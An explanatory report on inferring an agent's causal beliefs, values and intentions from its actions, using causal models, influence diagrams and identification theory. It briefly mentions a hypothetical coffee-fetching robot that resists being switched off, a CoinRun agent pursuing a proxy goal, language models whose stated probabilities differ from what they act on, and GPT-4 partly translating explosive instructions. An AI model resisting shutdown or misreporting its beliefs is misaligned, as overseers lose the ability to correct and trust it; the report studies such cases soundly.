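# Inferring an agent's causal beliefs and values from its interventions

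## What exactly is to be inferred when we watch an agent act?

An agent, whether a person, a government, a company or a piece of software, acts on a belief about what its action will cause and a desire for that result or for something it leads to. Inferring causal beliefs and values from behaviour means working backwards from the action to both. Economists have attempted versions of this since the 1930s in work on revealed preference, and computer scientists try to recover an agent's goal from its conduct through inverse reinforcement learning. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, writes that when an agent is uncertain what its actions will lead to, the observer has to infer both the probabilities it assigns and its preferences.

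Suppose an education foundation can fund one programme in a poor district, either training teachers (T) or paying stipends to families (S). It pays the stipends. Attendance (A) goes up, and perhaps learning (L) does too. The trustees may want children to learn, and believe that they will once they are in a classroom. Or the trustees may think children learn little there, but want them in school anyway because it keeps them from going out to work. Attendance is a means to learning in the first case and an end in the second, but the foundation pays the same stipends in both.

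### Causal models and interventions

Both explanations contain a claim about causes, and a causal model is a way to write such claims down exactly. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, build one from variables and equations. Factors outside the model determine the values of exogenous variables. Each endogenous variable has an equation that determines its value from the values of other variables. A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable. Whether a variable is exogenous or endogenous depends on who is deciding. Halpern and Piermont treat the interest rate as endogenous for the Federal Reserve, which sets it, and as exogenous for a company that only borrows at it.

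For the foundation, S, T, A and L belong inside. Household circumstances (H), such as income and the parents' interest in schooling, stay outside, and so does the general state of the schools (Q). The equations then have this shape:

S = f(H)
T = g(Q)
A = h(S, H)
L = k(A, T, Q)

The equation for S describes how families get stipends when the foundation does nothing, say through an old government scheme that parents must apply for. Each equation runs only from cause to effect. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) point out in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* that one can often rearrange an equation algebraically so that attendance gives information about stipends, but this does not make attendance a cause of stipends.

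The equations become a graph when we draw an arrow to each variable from every variable on the right-hand side of its equation. Among the inside variables this gives S → A → L and T → L. A missing arrow is a stronger claim than an arrow, because it rules out a direct influence, while an arrow only allows for one. This graph has no arrow from S to L. Someone who thought that families spend stipends on food, and that fed children learn better, would add one. The equations must not form a cycle, which ensures that each context gives every variable exactly one value. When real influences are cyclic, the usual remedy is to index the variables by time, so that this year's attendance affects next year's stipends.

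An intervention is an action that sets a variable to a value, overriding its usual equation. The notation do(S = 1) means that the equation for S is replaced with the constant 1 and every other equation stays the same. This differs from observing that S = 1. Under the old scheme, the families with stipends are the ones whose parents filled in the forms, and those parents might have sent their children to school anyway. Attendance among them, P(A | S = 1), could therefore be high even if stipends have no effect. The foundation's decision depends on P(A | do(S = 1)), the attendance that would follow if it gave out stipends regardless of what the parents were like. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates the same difference with smoke, which is evidence of fire but need not be when it comes from a smoke machine.

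An agent's causal beliefs are the causal model it acts on, together with its probabilities over contexts. These beliefs are specific to one agent at one time. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, gives the decision maker's background of beliefs, biases and experience its own node in the graph, which one might label with her name and the date. In Halpern and Piermont's version, the agent is certain of the equations and unsure only of the context. That looks too strict for a foundation that is unsure whether stipends work, and *Unintended Consequences* (2026) instead gives the agent probabilities over the equations. The two versions differ less than they seem to, because, as Levine notes, an agent unsure how its world works can treat the unknown workings as one more hidden variable. The foundation could likewise add an outside variable for "stipends work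 here" and put a probability on it.

### Values, expected utility and plans

Values enter as a utility function U, which gives a number to every outcome, an outcome being a complete list of values for the variables. Since an agent seldom knows which outcome it will get, it weighs each one by its probability under the intervention:

expected utility of do(X = x) = Σ P(outcome | do(X = x)) × U(outcome)

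The sum runs over all outcomes. To compute their probabilities from the causal model, we go through each context, replace the equation for X, solve the remaining equations, and add the context's probability to the total for the resulting outcome. Causal beliefs appear only in the first factor and values only in the second. But the agent's choice depends only on the sums of their products, which causes most of the difficulty of the subject.

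The classical reason to suppose that agents maximise such a sum, which Levine sets out, is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences over lotteries, meaning probability distributions on outcomes. Suppose the agent can compare any two lotteries, has no circular preferences, does not reverse its ranking abruptly when probabilities shift slightly, and keeps its ranking of two lotteries when both are mixed with the same third one in the same proportion. Then some utility function reproduces all its preferences, and the agent behaves as if it maximised the sum, whether or not it calculates anything. An observer can recover the utility function U only up to an arbitrary choice of zero point and unit, because U and aU + b (with a above zero) yield the same preferences.

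A plan, then, is an intervention, possibly conditional on what the agent observes, together with the causal beliefs and values that make it worth choosing. Going forwards is routine: given the beliefs and the values, compute the expected utilities and pick the largest. The inverse problem starts from the intervention and asks for the pair. From the foundation's choice the observer learns one thing,

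expected utility of do(S = 1) ≥ expected utility of do(T = 1),

and every pair of causal beliefs and values that satisfies this inequality remains a candidate.

### Four kinds of data

The number of combinations of beliefs and values that could explain an agent's behavior depends on what the observer sees. A single action is the weakest evidence. It yields one inequality for each option the agent passed over, and only if the observer knows what the options were. For example, if the government forbids outsiders to train teachers, we can't infer from the foundation's stipends what it thinks of training.

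Repeated choices reveal more than a single choice, especially when the terms vary. If a foundation faces the same two options every year and always pays stipends, the later years mostly show that the first choice was not a slip. An observer learns more by seeing what the foundation does when training becomes cheap. Paul Samuelson's original form of revealed preference relied on such variation, with one person choosing repeatedly at different prices. Manski calls this more a thought experiment than a practical proposal, since researchers rarely have such records for one person. The practical alternative, which Daniel McFadden developed in 1974, uses a sample of different people who each make one choice, and relies on assumptions about how preferences vary among them. If the same agent chooses differently under the same terms, the frequency of each choice is also informative, provided the observer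 assumes some rule that links how often the agent picks an option to how much better it finds that option.

Behaviour is stronger evidence still when the mechanisms in the environment change and the agent knows it. Suppose the teachers go on strike while the school buildings stay open. Trustees who pay for attendance only because they expect lessons to follow now have a reason to stop, while trustees who want children off the fields do not. Levine applies a similar test to a thermostat. If its output is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will keep the air conditioner running as the room gets colder. An agent that kept succeeding across such rewirings would need some grasp of what each mechanism does.

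Halpern and Piermont assume the most extensive data, a complete ranking of possible interventions, including those the agent will never carry out. Such a ranking covers many changed environments. For example, a law that forces every child into school is an intervention on A, so comparing do(S = 1, A = 1) with do(A = 1) shows whether the foundation would still value stipends under that law. But with four two-valued variables, each of which can be set to 0, set to 1 or left alone, there are 3⁴ = 81 interventions to rank, and including conditional ones raises the number above 10³⁰. Ambuehl and colleagues judge the number of choices impractically large for real subjects. Most agents can also intervene on only a few of the variables. The foundation can pay a family but cannot directly set how much a child learns.

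### Identification, and why it differs from having enough data

Identification concerns whether an observer with unlimited data of a given kind could determine the agent's causal beliefs and values. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) calls a quantity identified when, given the model's assumptions, unlimited data of the available type would determine it uniquely. *Identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008) calls two structures observationally equivalent when they imply the same distribution of observable data, and calls a model identifiable when no two distinct structures in it are observationally equivalent. Here each structure combines causal beliefs with values, and two such combinations are observationally equivalent when they predict the same behaviour in every situation observed.

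Manski analyzes the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as a sign that people care about fairness. Manski supposes that a proposer has one of two utility functions, either his own payoff or the product of both players' payoffs, and one of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. Of the six resulting types, two selfish and two fair-minded ones offer exactly half.

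A million more even splits from the same proposer would not rule out any of the four types. The problem is a lack of identification rather than a lack of data, which more observations of the same kind would fix. The even split does rule out some other types. A selfish proposer who thinks that even an offer of nothing has a one-in-two chance of acceptance would offer a quarter, and a fair-minded one who expects acceptance to become certain only when he gives everything away would offer two thirds. So the observer learns something about how the proposer's beliefs and values go together without learning either. This fits Dufour and Hsiao's definition, under which a feature is identifiable if it is the same in all observationally equivalent structures, even if those structures differ in other ways.

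An offer of a quarter, by contrast, would identify both the belief and the utility function, but only among Manski's six types. If a seventh type also offered a quarter, the offer would no longer identify both. Lewbel points out that identification always requires a model, even in a pure experiment, so a claim to have identified an agent's values is incomplete without its assumptions.

In the oldest textbook example, each recorded price and quantity of a good results from supply and demand together, much as each action results from beliefs and values together. In 1915, as Lewbel recounts, the economist Philip Wright recognised that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which sloped the wrong way, was really the supply curve. Demand had shifted, so the points traced out supply. Without that shift, more records would not have helped. The counterpart for the foundation is a change in its beliefs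 while its values stay fixed, or the reverse.

### What the agent believes, what is true, and what the agent says

An agent's "causal beliefs" are the model it acts on, whether or not that model is accurate. In Levine's example, a delivery drone's map marks a highway as the customer's address, so the drone sets the pizza down in traffic even though there is nothing wrong with its goal. An observer who assumes the map is accurate will wrongly conclude that the drone's goal was to leave the pizza on the highway.

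Economists routinely run this risk, since they commonly assume that people's expectations are correct and then infer preferences from their choices. Manski finds the assumption implausible, because people forming expectations face the same problems of inference as economists, who disagree among themselves. He points out that if young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what schooling will earn them, a researcher who assumes they take it into account may wrongly conclude that they do not care about earnings. Shachter gives an example from bidding for contracts. For years the accepted model assumed that, once a company knew its own bid, rivals' bids held no further information about what the contract was worth. Analysts found the error only after studying bidding patterns that had cost oil companies many extra millions of dollars on Gulf Coast leases. Anyone who assumed those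 companies had a correct model would have inferred that they valued the leases more than they did.

An agent's reported beliefs can differ from its actual beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true probability, the agent's own probability and the one it reports, and tests whether the last two could be the same. Yamin and colleagues gave language models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a condition, then in a separate session asked the models to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the reported probability captured all the relevant information a model acted on, its decision would not help predict whether the patient had the condition once the report was known. The decision did help in all sixteen combinations of model and medical task. Adding it to the report cut the error in predicting the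 patient's state by about 5% on average for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, and by about 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that passing the test would not have proved the reports sincere, since a sophisticated enough agent could misreport and still pass.

How well people's stated causal beliefs predict their choices seems to depend a good deal on how they are asked. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an experiment by Ambuehl and Huang in which subjects spent a hundred rounds with a system of three two-valued variables, then gave probabilities for the results of interventions and drew causal diagrams. The probabilities predicted their choices well, but the diagrams predicted neither their choices nor the probabilities. This is one laboratory study, and evidence comparing the methods is scarce, but it gives some reason to ask the foundation's trustees what attendance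 would be without the stipends before relying on the chart of arrows in their annual report.

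## How does such a model tell an agent's ends from its means and side effects?

When the foundation pays stipends (S), more children go to school, some of them may learn more, and the shops in the district sell more food (F). A causal model shows all of these as effects of S, but does not mark the one the trustees are paying for. To mark it, we add the trustees' decision and their utility to the graph, making the graph a causal influence diagram.

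### Decision, chance and utility nodes

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define a causal influence diagram as a graph without cycles that has three kinds of node. A decision node is a variable the agent sets. A utility node holds a number the agent wants to be large, and no arrow leaves it. Every other variable is a chance node and keeps its usual equation. Arrows into chance and utility nodes are causal, as before, but an arrow into a decision node is an information link, meaning the agent knows that variable's value when it chooses. Decision analysts used influence diagrams long before this, but their arrows did not have to run from cause to effect.

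In the foundation's diagram, S becomes the decision node and loses its old equation, S = f(H), with no replacement until the trustees choose one. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes decision variables as having no probability distribution until the agent picks one. If the trustees read last year's attendance figures before they decide, an information link runs from those figures to S, and the trustees can adopt a conditional intervention such as "pay stipends if attendance was below 60%, otherwise do not". Everitt and colleagues call any such rule a policy. Once the trustees choose a policy, the diagram and its equations form an ordinary causal model again.

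The two explanations of the stipends now give different diagrams:

Trustees who want learning: S → A → L → U
Trustees who want attendance: S → A → U, with A → L as a side branch

Both diagrams also contain S → F, and an arrow S → U for what the stipends cost.

A diagram of this kind can represent the world as the agent pictures it or the world as it is. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses the agent's picture to define what the agent intends, and the real situation when an observer has only behaviour to go on. It illustrates the difference with an old example from philosophy. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, gets so nervous that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. In a diagram of the real situation, hitting the pedestrian brings about the death Louis wants. In Louis's own diagram the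 pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so he did not kill his uncle intentionally. Relying on the real diagram can also lead an observer to miss an intention. In the foundation's case, if children learn nothing in the district's schools, the real diagram has no arrow from A to L, so the observer could not explain the stipends by a wish for learning.

### What the paths show

An end has a direct arrow into the utility node, while a means lies on a path from the decision to the utility node but has no direct arrow into it. A side effect is a result the agent foresees but has no reason to act on, so the agent would make the same choice without it. Shop sales are a side effect in both of the foundation's diagrams because no path leads from F to U.

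Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if some path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. For any graph with such a path, there are some equations and probabilities under which the agent intends the outcome, but they need not be the ones the agent believes. Suppose the stipends push up food prices for families that receive none, and the trustees mind this. Prices then lie on a path from the decision to the utility, as attendance does, although the trustees would rather avoid the effect. The graph alone cannot show whether the trustees welcome an effect or put up with it. Everitt and colleagues say that their graphical results also cannot compare the strength of different incentives.

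Philosophers call this foreseeing without intending. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) describes the problem it causes in formal logic. If a logic includes the rule that whoever intends something also intends its necessary consequences, every necessary side effect counts as intended. A causal model lets an observer avoid this problem by supposing that the effect is blocked even if the agent acts, or that it occurs even if the agent doesn't, and then working out what the agent would do.

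### Blocking the effect

Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, argues that even a complete and correct causal model doesn't show which effects of an action the agent intended, because all the effects occur together. Compagno therefore uses a counterfactual test, in which an effect is intended if the agent would not have acted without having it as an aim. For example, the hypothesis that people practise sport in order to be fit holds if they would not practise it without having fitness as an aim.

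1. Draw the causal model, and mark one variable as the action and one of its effects as the supposed aim.
2. List the rival aims. Some lie further along the same path (fit people live longer), some lie on another branch (athletes win medals), and some lie between the action and the supposed aim (athletes lose weight, which makes them fit).
3. Block the rivals that lie further along or on another branch, and see whether people keep practising as often. One could bar them from competitions, or force them to smoke so that they will not live longer. If they carry on, they were not doing it for the medals or the extra years.
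4. For a rival that lies in between, block the supposed aim instead. Preventing weight loss would prevent fitness too, so the observer leaves weight loss alone and prevents fitness, say with a diet that contains no protein. If people now give up sport, they wanted to be fit. If they carry on, losing weight may have been enough for them.

Nobody will get approval for the smoking experiment, but Compagno thinks that observational data can sometimes replace it if the observer adjusts for common causes such as age, which affects both how much people train and whether they win. The method also works only if people know about the blocking, because an athlete who hasn't heard that the competition is cancelled will keep training for it.

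### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward and colleagues instead imagine that a different action would also be guaranteed to cause the outcome. In the first version of their definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would then be just as good for the agent. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if he were sure to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

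They then refine the definition twice. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to save tax, and no one of these would be enough to make her give. The observer therefore has to guarantee a set of outcomes, and the set must be as small as possible, or the charity's newsletter would count as one of her reasons. The other refinement concerns contexts. An agent intends an outcome only in contexts where its action makes the difference, so the foundation does not intend the attendance of a child who would have gone to school without a stipend. For attendance alone, the condition is

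expected utility of do(S = 1) ≤ expected utility of do(S = 0), with A held at the value it would take under do(S = 1)

where A is held fixed only in the contexts that are needed to reach the inequality.

The answer can also depend on what the observer compares the action with. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), on which Ward and colleagues build, gives the example of a philanthropist who picks a programme that supports five schools and four clinics over one that supports two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either programme costs 1 to run. If five schools were guaranteed, he would switch to the other programme, which supports more clinics, so comparing his choice with every alternative leads to the odd conclusion that he intends only the schools. Comparing it only with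 doing nothing leads to the conclusion that he intends both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may reasonably disagree about the right comparison.

Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version for observers who know neither the agent's beliefs nor its utility. The observer fixes the outcome in the real environment and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent chooses the best policy under every possible intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so, but few real agents meet this standard. Fixing an outcome can also change other things that affect the agent's behaviour. The language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward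 and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or that the name made it give more weight to being harmless.

### Do the trustees intend attendance?

An example with invented numbers shows where the two tests give different results. Suppose a stipend costs 1 and raises a child's chance of attending from 50% to 90%. Suppose also that a child who attends has a 50% chance of learning, and a child who stays away learns nothing. Trustees who want learning value it at 10, and trustees who want attendance value it at 5. The table gives the expected utility per child of paying the stipend and of keeping the money.

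| Situation | Want learning: pay / keep | Want attendance: pay / keep |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 3.5 / 2.5 | 3.5 / 2.5 |
| Attendance guaranteed at the level stipends would produce | 3.5 / 4.5 | 3.5 / 4.5 |
| Learning guaranteed at the level stipends would produce | 3.5 / 4.5 | 3.5 / 2.5 |
| Learning blocked | −1 / 0 | 3.5 / 2.5 |
| Attendance blocked | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 |

With attendance guaranteed, both groups of trustees would rather keep the money, so both intend attendance under Ward and colleagues' definition. Compagno's test gives a different answer for the trustees who want learning. Because learning lies further along the path than attendance, the observer blocks it, and these trustees stop paying. Their end was therefore learning, and attendance was only a means. The trustees who want attendance keep paying when learning is blocked and stop when attendance is blocked, so attendance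 passes the test as their end.

The two tests give different results for means. Ward and colleagues want means to count as intended. In one of their examples, a robot sent to fetch coffee resists anyone who tries to switch it off on the way, and people who share a building with it will want to know that it intends to resist. Compagno's usage is more convenient for finding out what an agent values, since it keeps the word "intended" for ends. But much of the disagreement is about how to use the word. If the observer asks about learning instead of attendance, guaranteeing learning and blocking it both distinguish the two groups of trustees.

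Trustees who want both attendance and learning, and would pay for either, are harder to classify. They would still pay if learning were blocked, so Compagno's test wrongly rules out learning as an end. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found a similar fault in their own definition, using the example of a student who wants good grades both for their own sake and for the job they lead to. Guaranteeing the grades also guarantees the job, so the smallest sufficient set contains only the grades, and the student seems not to intend the job. They fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring. The observer can then guarantee the accomplishment and the job without intervening on the grades, so both count as intended. For the foundation, the extra variable would be "the child is not out at work".

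### Why a means can look like an end

The top row of the table is the same for both groups because they place the same value on attendance. If trustees value learning at v and believe that attending raises a child's chance of learning by q, they value attendance at q × v. Here that is 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is also the value that the other group places on attendance for its own sake. The two groups will therefore make the same choice about stipends, school buses, free uniforms or anything else that affects learning only through attendance. So will trustees who value learning at 50 but think attendance raises the chance of it by only 0.1. The groups' choices can differ only when an option affects learning by another route, as teacher training does, or when something changes q.

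In the video game CoinRun, the player runs through a level to collect a coin. The coin is always at the right-hand end in the standard version, so an agent that wants the coin behaves the same way as one that wants to reach the end. Ward and colleagues discuss experiments in which researchers put the coin directly in front of a trained agent. The agent still went to the end of the level, so the coin had not been its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many different places did change course.

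### Cases that fit badly

Some agents value an act in itself. A trustee may think that the rich owe money to the poor and want the foundation to pay regardless of the results. The diagram shows this as an arrow directly from S to U, and guaranteeing attendance and learning will not make the trustee stop. The observer can split S into "the family receives a stipend" and "the foundation pays it", because someone else could then supply the stipend. This works better than adding a variable for the feature of the act that matters, much as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use variables for whether an action is difficult or dangerous. If the added variable is "the foundation has given", and this is true by definition whenever the foundation pays, nobody can guarantee it while the foundation keeps its money. With either method, the observer should limit such variables in advance, since valuing the act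 itself can explain any action.

Rules that an agent will not break are harder to model. Suppose the trustees will not bribe officials to enrol children, however many it would help. If a bribe carries a penalty of 1,000 and each child's attendance is worth 5, the model has them pay the bribe once it would put 201 more children in school. An infinite penalty does not help, because every programme with any risk that an employee pays a bribe then has an expected utility of minus infinity, and the trustees cannot rank these programmes. The observer can instead remove bribery from the list of options, but then cannot distinguish trustees who refuse to bribe from trustees who are unable to. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner meet the same difficulty with a man who acts with a gun to his head, who intended the act if we count refusing as an option, but not otherwise.

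A third repair ranks the rule above everything else, so that the trustees compare programmes by utility only when they satisfy the rule equally well. *A logic for instrumental obligation* (2025) combines causal models with rankings of this general kind, which deontic logicians call priority structures. However, a strict ranking violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, which rules out abrupt reversals of preference when probabilities shift slightly, so no single utility function can represent it.

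The formal definitions also assume that the agent makes a single decision, but a foundation that pays stipends this year may not have decided what to do next year. In a post for the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. The observer can treat the whole sequence as one decision, a policy fixed at the start, but then can't tell which step serves which purpose. The observer can instead study one step and hold the others fixed, but this is often unrealistic. For example, trustees who learned that attendance was guaranteed would revise next year's plans too.

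Ward and colleagues take from Hal Ashton's work on intent in algorithms the condition that an agent can intend the results of its future actions only if it is committed to taking them. Choosing a whole policy at once satisfies this condition. This approach suits trustees who have resolved to train teachers next year if attendance passes 80%, but not trustees who are still undecided. For them, one can model next year's decision as a chance node, using their own forecast of what they will do. But trustees who merely think they may train teachers would then count as intending the learning that results, which Ashton's condition was meant to exclude.

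## Why does an observed choice fit many combinations of beliefs and values?

Suppose stipends and teacher training cost the same, and the foundation's trustees, who care only about results, choose stipends. In two possible accounts of their reasons, again with invented numbers, the trustees believe that a child will attend school with probability 0.8 if the foundation pays stipends and 0.5 if it trains teachers.

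Account B explains the choice by the trustees' beliefs. They value only learning, and they think a child is more likely to learn under stipends. Account V explains it by their values. They think training is better for learning, but they care more about attendance. In the table, A is 1 if the child attends, L is 1 if the child learns, and each is 0 otherwise.

| | Chance of attending: stipends / training | Chance of learning: stipends / training | Utility | Expected utility: stipends / training |
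|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account B | 0.8 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.5 | L | 0.60 / 0.50 |
| Account V | 0.8 / 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.7A + 0.3L | 0.68 / 0.53 |

Under account V, stipends score 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68 and training scores 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, so stipends score higher under both accounts. But a teachers' union that wanted the money spent on training would have to argue with the trustees about how children learn if account B is right, or about what schools are for if account V is right.

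The choice does exclude some combinations. Trustees with the beliefs of account V and the values of account B would expect 0.4 from stipends and 0.6 from training, so they would have trained teachers. If trustees with V's beliefs put a weight w on attendance and 1 − w on learning, they pay stipends only if 0.3w ≥ 0.2(1 − w), so w must be at least 0.4. An observer who already knew the trustees' beliefs would therefore learn something about their values. But an observer who knew only that the weight was 0.7 would learn little about their beliefs, only that they don't expect stipends to lower the chance of learning by more than 0.7 compared with training.

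### Any belief or any utility can explain one choice

The choice of stipends fits any utility function U over the four combinations of attendance and learning, not just the foundation's, as long as U is not constant. Some combination then has a higher utility than another, and trustees who believe that stipends are certain to produce the better one and training the worse one will pay stipends. Even trustees who want children to stay ignorant will pay them if they believe that stipends keep children from learning and training does not. The causal graph drawn earlier allows these beliefs because training has its own arrow to learning, so the equations can give the two programmes any results. The argument assumes that the trustees value only results. Someone who hates handing out money more than any result could make up for will not pay stipends, whatever they believe.

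The reverse also holds. Fix the beliefs, and let p(o) be the probability of outcome o under stipends and q(o) its probability under training. If the two differ for some outcome, give the trustees the utility U(o) = p(o) − q(o), so that they like an outcome to the extent that stipends make it more likely. Then

expected utility of stipends − expected utility of training = Σ [p(o) − q(o)] × U(o) = Σ [p(o) − q(o)]²,

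which is above zero. And if U is constant, or the trustees expect the same results from both programmes, the options tie and paying stipends is still no mistake. One choice between two options therefore rules out no beliefs and no utility function taken separately. It rules out only pairs.

With three or more options, the choice can provide a little information about beliefs alone. Suppose the trustees think stipends would produce an even mixture of the results of training and the results of school buses. Whatever the trustees want, the expected utility of stipends is then the average of the other two, so it cannot be higher than both. They would choose stipends only if all three options tied.

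### Trading probability against utility

Repeated choices under different terms rule out more pairs, but one kind of ambiguity survives any number of them. Suppose each intervention leads to one outcome in each context, as it does when the agent is certain of the equations. Write U(c, x) for the utility of what intervention x brings about in context c. The expected utility of x is then

Σ P(c) × U(c, x).

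We can choose a positive number k for each context, multiply the context's probability by k, and divide every utility in that context by k. Each product of probability and utility stays the same, since kP × U/k = P × U. The only restriction is that the new probabilities must add up to 1.

Suppose the foundation's district has either good schools or poor ones, and the trustees at first think both equally likely. If k is 1.6 for good schools and 0.4 for poor ones, the probabilities change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2).

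| | Good schools | Poor schools | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Utility of stipends | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Utility of training | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Rescaled probabilities | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Utility of stipends | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Utility of training | 2.5 | 12.5 | 4.5 |

The same holds for every other intervention, including conditional ones, so even an observer with a complete ranking could not tell whether the trustees think good schools are as likely as poor ones or four times as likely. An observer can also add a different constant to the utilities in each context. This changes the expected utility of every intervention by the same amount, because no intervention can change the context.

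The drawback of the rescaling is that the same result can now be worth different amounts in different contexts. If the original trustees valued a child's learning equally everywhere, the rescaled trustees value it four times as much where schools are poor. That preference could be reasonable, since reading is a rarer skill there. Decision theorists call this kind of utility state-dependent, where "state" is their usual word for what this report calls a context.

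*State-Dependent Utilities* (Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, 1990) uses an example about currencies to show that it isn't always clear which utility stays constant. In a version with simple numbers, a peso will turn out to be either strong (worth 4 cents) or weak (worth 1 cent), and a trader who values money in proportion to its amount in cents thinks both equally likely. To her, a ticket that pays one peso if the peso is strong is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 cents, and a ticket that pays one peso if it is weak is worth half a cent. An observer who assumes that a peso is always worth the same to her will see that she pays four times as much for the first ticket, and will conclude that she gives a strong peso a probability of 0.8. An observer who assumes that a cent is always worth the same to her will conclude that she gives it a probability of 0.5, and both observers will predict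 all her trades correctly.

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the classic derivation of probabilities and utilities from choices alone, assumes that an agent's ranking of two consequences does not depend on the context, and that which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. With Savage's other assumptions, these two yield a single probability for each event and a utility function that does not take the context as an input. They exclude, for example, someone who prefers an umbrella to sunglasses only when it rains, unless the observer redescribes the consequences as staying dry and seeing well.

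Savage's assumptions do not exclude the rescaled trustees, however, because the assumptions concern choices, and the rescaled trustees make exactly the same choices as the original ones. Excluding them requires a further convention, that a given consequence has the same utility in every context. The economist Edi Karni has pressed this point in several works. Both he and Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane have looked for ways to do without the convention, using hypothetical choices between prizes that include the context. For instance, the trustees might say whether they would rather have a child learn in a district with good schools or in one with poor schools. No foundation ever faces that choice, so the answer is testimony about values rather than behaviour.

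### If the agent may be irrational

So far the trustees have always picked the option that was best according to their own beliefs and values. Real people make mistakes, often the same ones repeatedly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about an agent without knowing how rational it is.

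This set-up divides the agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function R serves as a utility function and assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy π. It includes all of the agent's reasoning, biases and false beliefs, so causal beliefs are only one part of it. A planner and a reward function explain the policy if p(R) = π. The observer already knows how the environment works and what the agent's whole policy is, so it would learn nothing by watching the agent for longer.

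Any reward function R is compatible with an observed policy π, because it can be paired with a planner p that produces π no matter what reward function it receives, so p(R) = π. For example, trustees who want empty classrooms would still pay stipends if their way of making decisions led to stipends whatever they wanted. This differs from the older ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Rescaling a reward function is harmless, and if an agent is known to be optimal, watching it in many environments can remove much of the remaining doubt. When the planner is unknown, more environments need not help.

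Someone who wants to serve the trustees also cannot avoid the risk by choosing a cautious policy. The regret of a policy is how much it loses, according to some reward function, compared with the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from earlier work on corrupted rewards, which shows that every policy has at least half of the greatest possible regret under some reward function. To see why, take a reward function R with the largest possible gap between the best and worst policies, and suppose the trustees might want either R or its opposite, −R. A policy's regret under R is its distance from the best policy, and its regret under −R is its distance from the worst. These distances add up to the whole gap, so at least one of them must be half of it or more.

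Results like these are common in the theory of learning, and the usual way out is Occam's razor: among the explanations that fit, prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, and they point to three explanations that any policy has:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces π regardless.
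- The agent wants only to do what π prescribes. It gets 1 for the prescribed action and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent wants to avoid doing what π prescribes, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

They call these pairs degenerate. Writing one down takes the policy and a few extra lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter than the policy, because running its planner on its reward function produces the policy. So all three are close to the shortest possible explanations.

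A sensible explanation also has an opposite of nearly the same length. If (p, R) fits, then so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward function as if it were its negative, because the two minus signs cancel. Trustees who competently pursue their goal of helping children learn behave just like trustees who want children not to learn but always act as if they wanted the opposite.

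Armstrong and Mindermann consider several repairs. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because a planner that ignores the reward function runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because one part of each of the three pairs is trivial. Requiring the two parts to be about equally long still allows an explanation that uses one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest. The argument does depend on the programming language, since somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character 0, but they would have to know that explanation first.

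### How strong is the argument from simplicity?

To show that Occam's razor leads to a degenerate pair, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible explanation to be longer than the degenerate ones, which they conjecture. Their best evidence is how much detail a sensible explanation has to contain. In one experiment, people were reminded of the last digits of their social security numbers, and those digits then affected what they would pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that calls this a bias has to specify how large the bias is for each product and each person. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, both between and within cultures, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Despite many attempts, nobody has yet found a simple procedure for inferring values from behaviour.

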